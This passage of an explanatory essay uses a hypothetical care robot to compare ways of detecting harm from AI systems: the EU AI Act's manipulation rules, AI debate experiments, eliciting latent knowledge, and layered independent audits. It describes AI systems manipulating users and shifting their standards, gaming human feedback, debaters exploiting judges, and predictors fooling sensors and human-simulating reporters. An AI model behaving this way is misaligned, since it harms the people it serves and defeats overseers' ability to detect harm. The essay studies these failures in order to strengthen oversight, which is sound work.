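- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

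The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, so the client's daughter could complain even if her mother was content. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, and according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice.

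The Act doesn't define significant harm. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and list several considerations: how severe and intense the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it accumulates, how vulnerable the victims are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Their examples of minor physical harm include bruises that have no significant or lasting consequences.

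So the client's bruises alone would probably not be enough. But she is in her eighties, the bruises return every week, and she may also have become anxious or isolated. Under the guidelines, a regulator would have to weigh all of this, since short-lived effects can matter if they are frequent and different harms can add up.

The regulator would also have to connect the harm to a decision. The robot bruised her before it gave any lectures, so the lectures can't have caused the first bruises. They may have caused later ones, if she would otherwise have asked for a different robot. The regulator would then have to decide whether the lectures were manipulation or lawful persuasion, which the provision doesn't prohibit.

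The test takes better account of people's own judgement than an injury count does. If the client understands her options and chooses the rough robot because it is quicker, nothing has impaired her decision, and the provision doesn't apply. The test is also harder to game than a number, because investigators can look at the whole case. But a company could still keep each harm small and leave little evidence of how the harms add up. Psychological harm is particularly easy to miss, and the guidelines acknowledge that it is difficult to measure. An investigation also takes far too long to provide a weekly training signal.

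### Helping her to judge

The company could instead keep the client as the judge and give her an adviser other than the robot. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. One system might argue that she fell because she was clumsy, and the other might point to the missing tablets.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after questioning the AI systems. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

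A single adviser who was wrong could do more damage than the overall figure suggests. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. A client alone with a care robot is in much the same position, since she hears one persuasive account of her week from a robot that may benefit if she believes it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is worthwhile, but 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. Accuracy also seemed to rise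 on related questions the debate hadn't covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant.

In the same study, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and the researchers weighted their votes. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could have been chance. A company that replaced the client with a cheaper AI judge couldn't assume that debate would make the judge more accurate.

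Critiques are a simpler form of help, in which a second system only has to find fault with the first one's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a version in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. The paper is mainly about producing rewards for training, so it is only indirect evidence about whether critiques make people more accurate. It cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which found that debate succeeded more often than the other methods tested, but that every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

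Debaters can also learn to win without being right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the AI judge. They cite another 2026 study in which debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback did. So debate can reduce gaming without removing the incentive for it.

Asking later can also help. If the nurse asks about the fall after a month, the bruise may have turned out to be a fracture, or the pharmacy may have telephoned. In the Air Force Academy study, grades in later courses revealed what the students' ratings had missed. But a delay works only if new evidence reaches the person, and it may not reach the client, because the robot still reads her post to her. The two debate studies recorded people's answers straight after the arguments, so they don't show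 how long the corrections last.

All these methods leave more to the client's judgement than an injury count does, because she can hear both sides and still disagree with the nurse. But the debate experiments used questions with known answers. Debaters can help her find out whether the robot gave her two tablets, but there may be no agreed answer on whether bruises matter, and so nothing to check her verdict against. Two skilled debaters might also change her standard, as the lectures did.

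### Harms that only the system can detect

Debate and delay only work if somebody could eventually recognise the harm. Suppose instead that the robot's sensors pick up tiny changes in how the client walks. The robot uses these to predict, long before any doctor could tell, that a new drug is slowly damaging her nerves. The prediction is somewhere in the robot's calculations, but the company can't read it.

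Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting an AI system to reveal such information "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans let a thief take the diamond but make the cameras show it anyway. The AI has to take account of this tampering to predict the video correctly.

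The obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can't supply correct answers about tampering that they can't detect, so they train the reporter on easier cases in which they are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- A direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and reports it.
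- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

The person is right in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers. Training compares only those answers, so it can't select for the honest reporter. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter.

For the client, the company might train a reporter on 100 cases that doctors have examined, including broken hips and harmless soreness. The direct translator and the simulator would both get all 100 right. If asked about the client's nerve damage, the direct translator would report it, but the simulator would report that she is well, because her doctors would believe so. If the doctors had mislabelled two of the 100 cases, the direct translator would match only 98 labels and the simulator would match all 100, so training would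 favour the simulator.

More tests of the same sort don't help, because people have to write the answer key. Harder cases can distinguish the two reporters if experts can discover the truth through special effort, such as a biopsy. But a simulator could then learn to predict what those experts would believe, and the tests would again fail to distinguish the reporters on harms that even the experts miss.

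Another approach is to look inside the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to favour reporters that aren't useful for predicting what a person will believe, since a reporter that simulates a person has to model that person's reasoning. But honest answers also help predict beliefs, because people are right about most ordinary things. Anyone who knows that the client's hip is broken can predict that her doctor will think so.

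Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. They say nobody had a good argument that training wouldn't produce a simulator, but they don't claim that it always would. In 2021, they thought many promising approaches remained unexplored.

They also chose questions with clear factual answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest reporter could tell the client that a drug is damaging her nerves. Whether relief from pain is worth the damage is a different question, and she may be better able to answer it than the robot or her doctors. So a solution to their problem would give her information she needs without overruling her.

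### Using several measures together

Reports and indicators can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The company could train the robot on the nurse's findings and the pharmacy's tablet counts, and use the Sunday answers only to audit it. The robot would then get no reward for talking the client out of minding her bruises. If it kept her in bed to avoid bruising her, the photographs would look good, but she could still enter an 8 on Sunday.

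When the measures disagree, the company should investigate:

| Her answers | Nurse's findings | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Injuries | The robot has hidden the harm or changed her standard, or she accepts the injuries for reasons of her own |
| Serious harm | No injuries | The robot humiliates or confines her, or she wants her human carer back |

In each row, one possible explanation is that the client is right and the nurse's findings are incomplete. If the company always trusted the nurse, it could overrule a client who was right, but if it always trusted the client, it would lose its protection against gaming. A disagreement between them is a reason to send someone to talk to the client in private.

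An audit also becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between robots. Suppose a harmful version of the software has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries up to 50 harmful versions and releases the first that passes, there is a 92% chance that one will get through. To keep the audit useful, the company has to limit retries and find the cause of each failure.

The measures also have to be independent. If three checks each miss a harm one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the robot to let visitors in, pass on letters and describe the client's week, they may all miss it together one time in ten. The nurse should therefore have her own key, and the pharmacy should be able to telephone the client directly.

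Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they are unwilling to rely on them because an AI with a sophisticated enough plan might get around them all. In their example, an AI is supposed to guard a diamond, and they think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from that AI.

Disagreement between measures can warn the company only if at least one of them detects the harm. The company would get no warning of the nerve damage, because neither the client nor the nurse could detect it. It would also get no warning if the robot slowly talked the client out of her hope of travelling, because she wouldn't complain and the nurse would have nothing to find.
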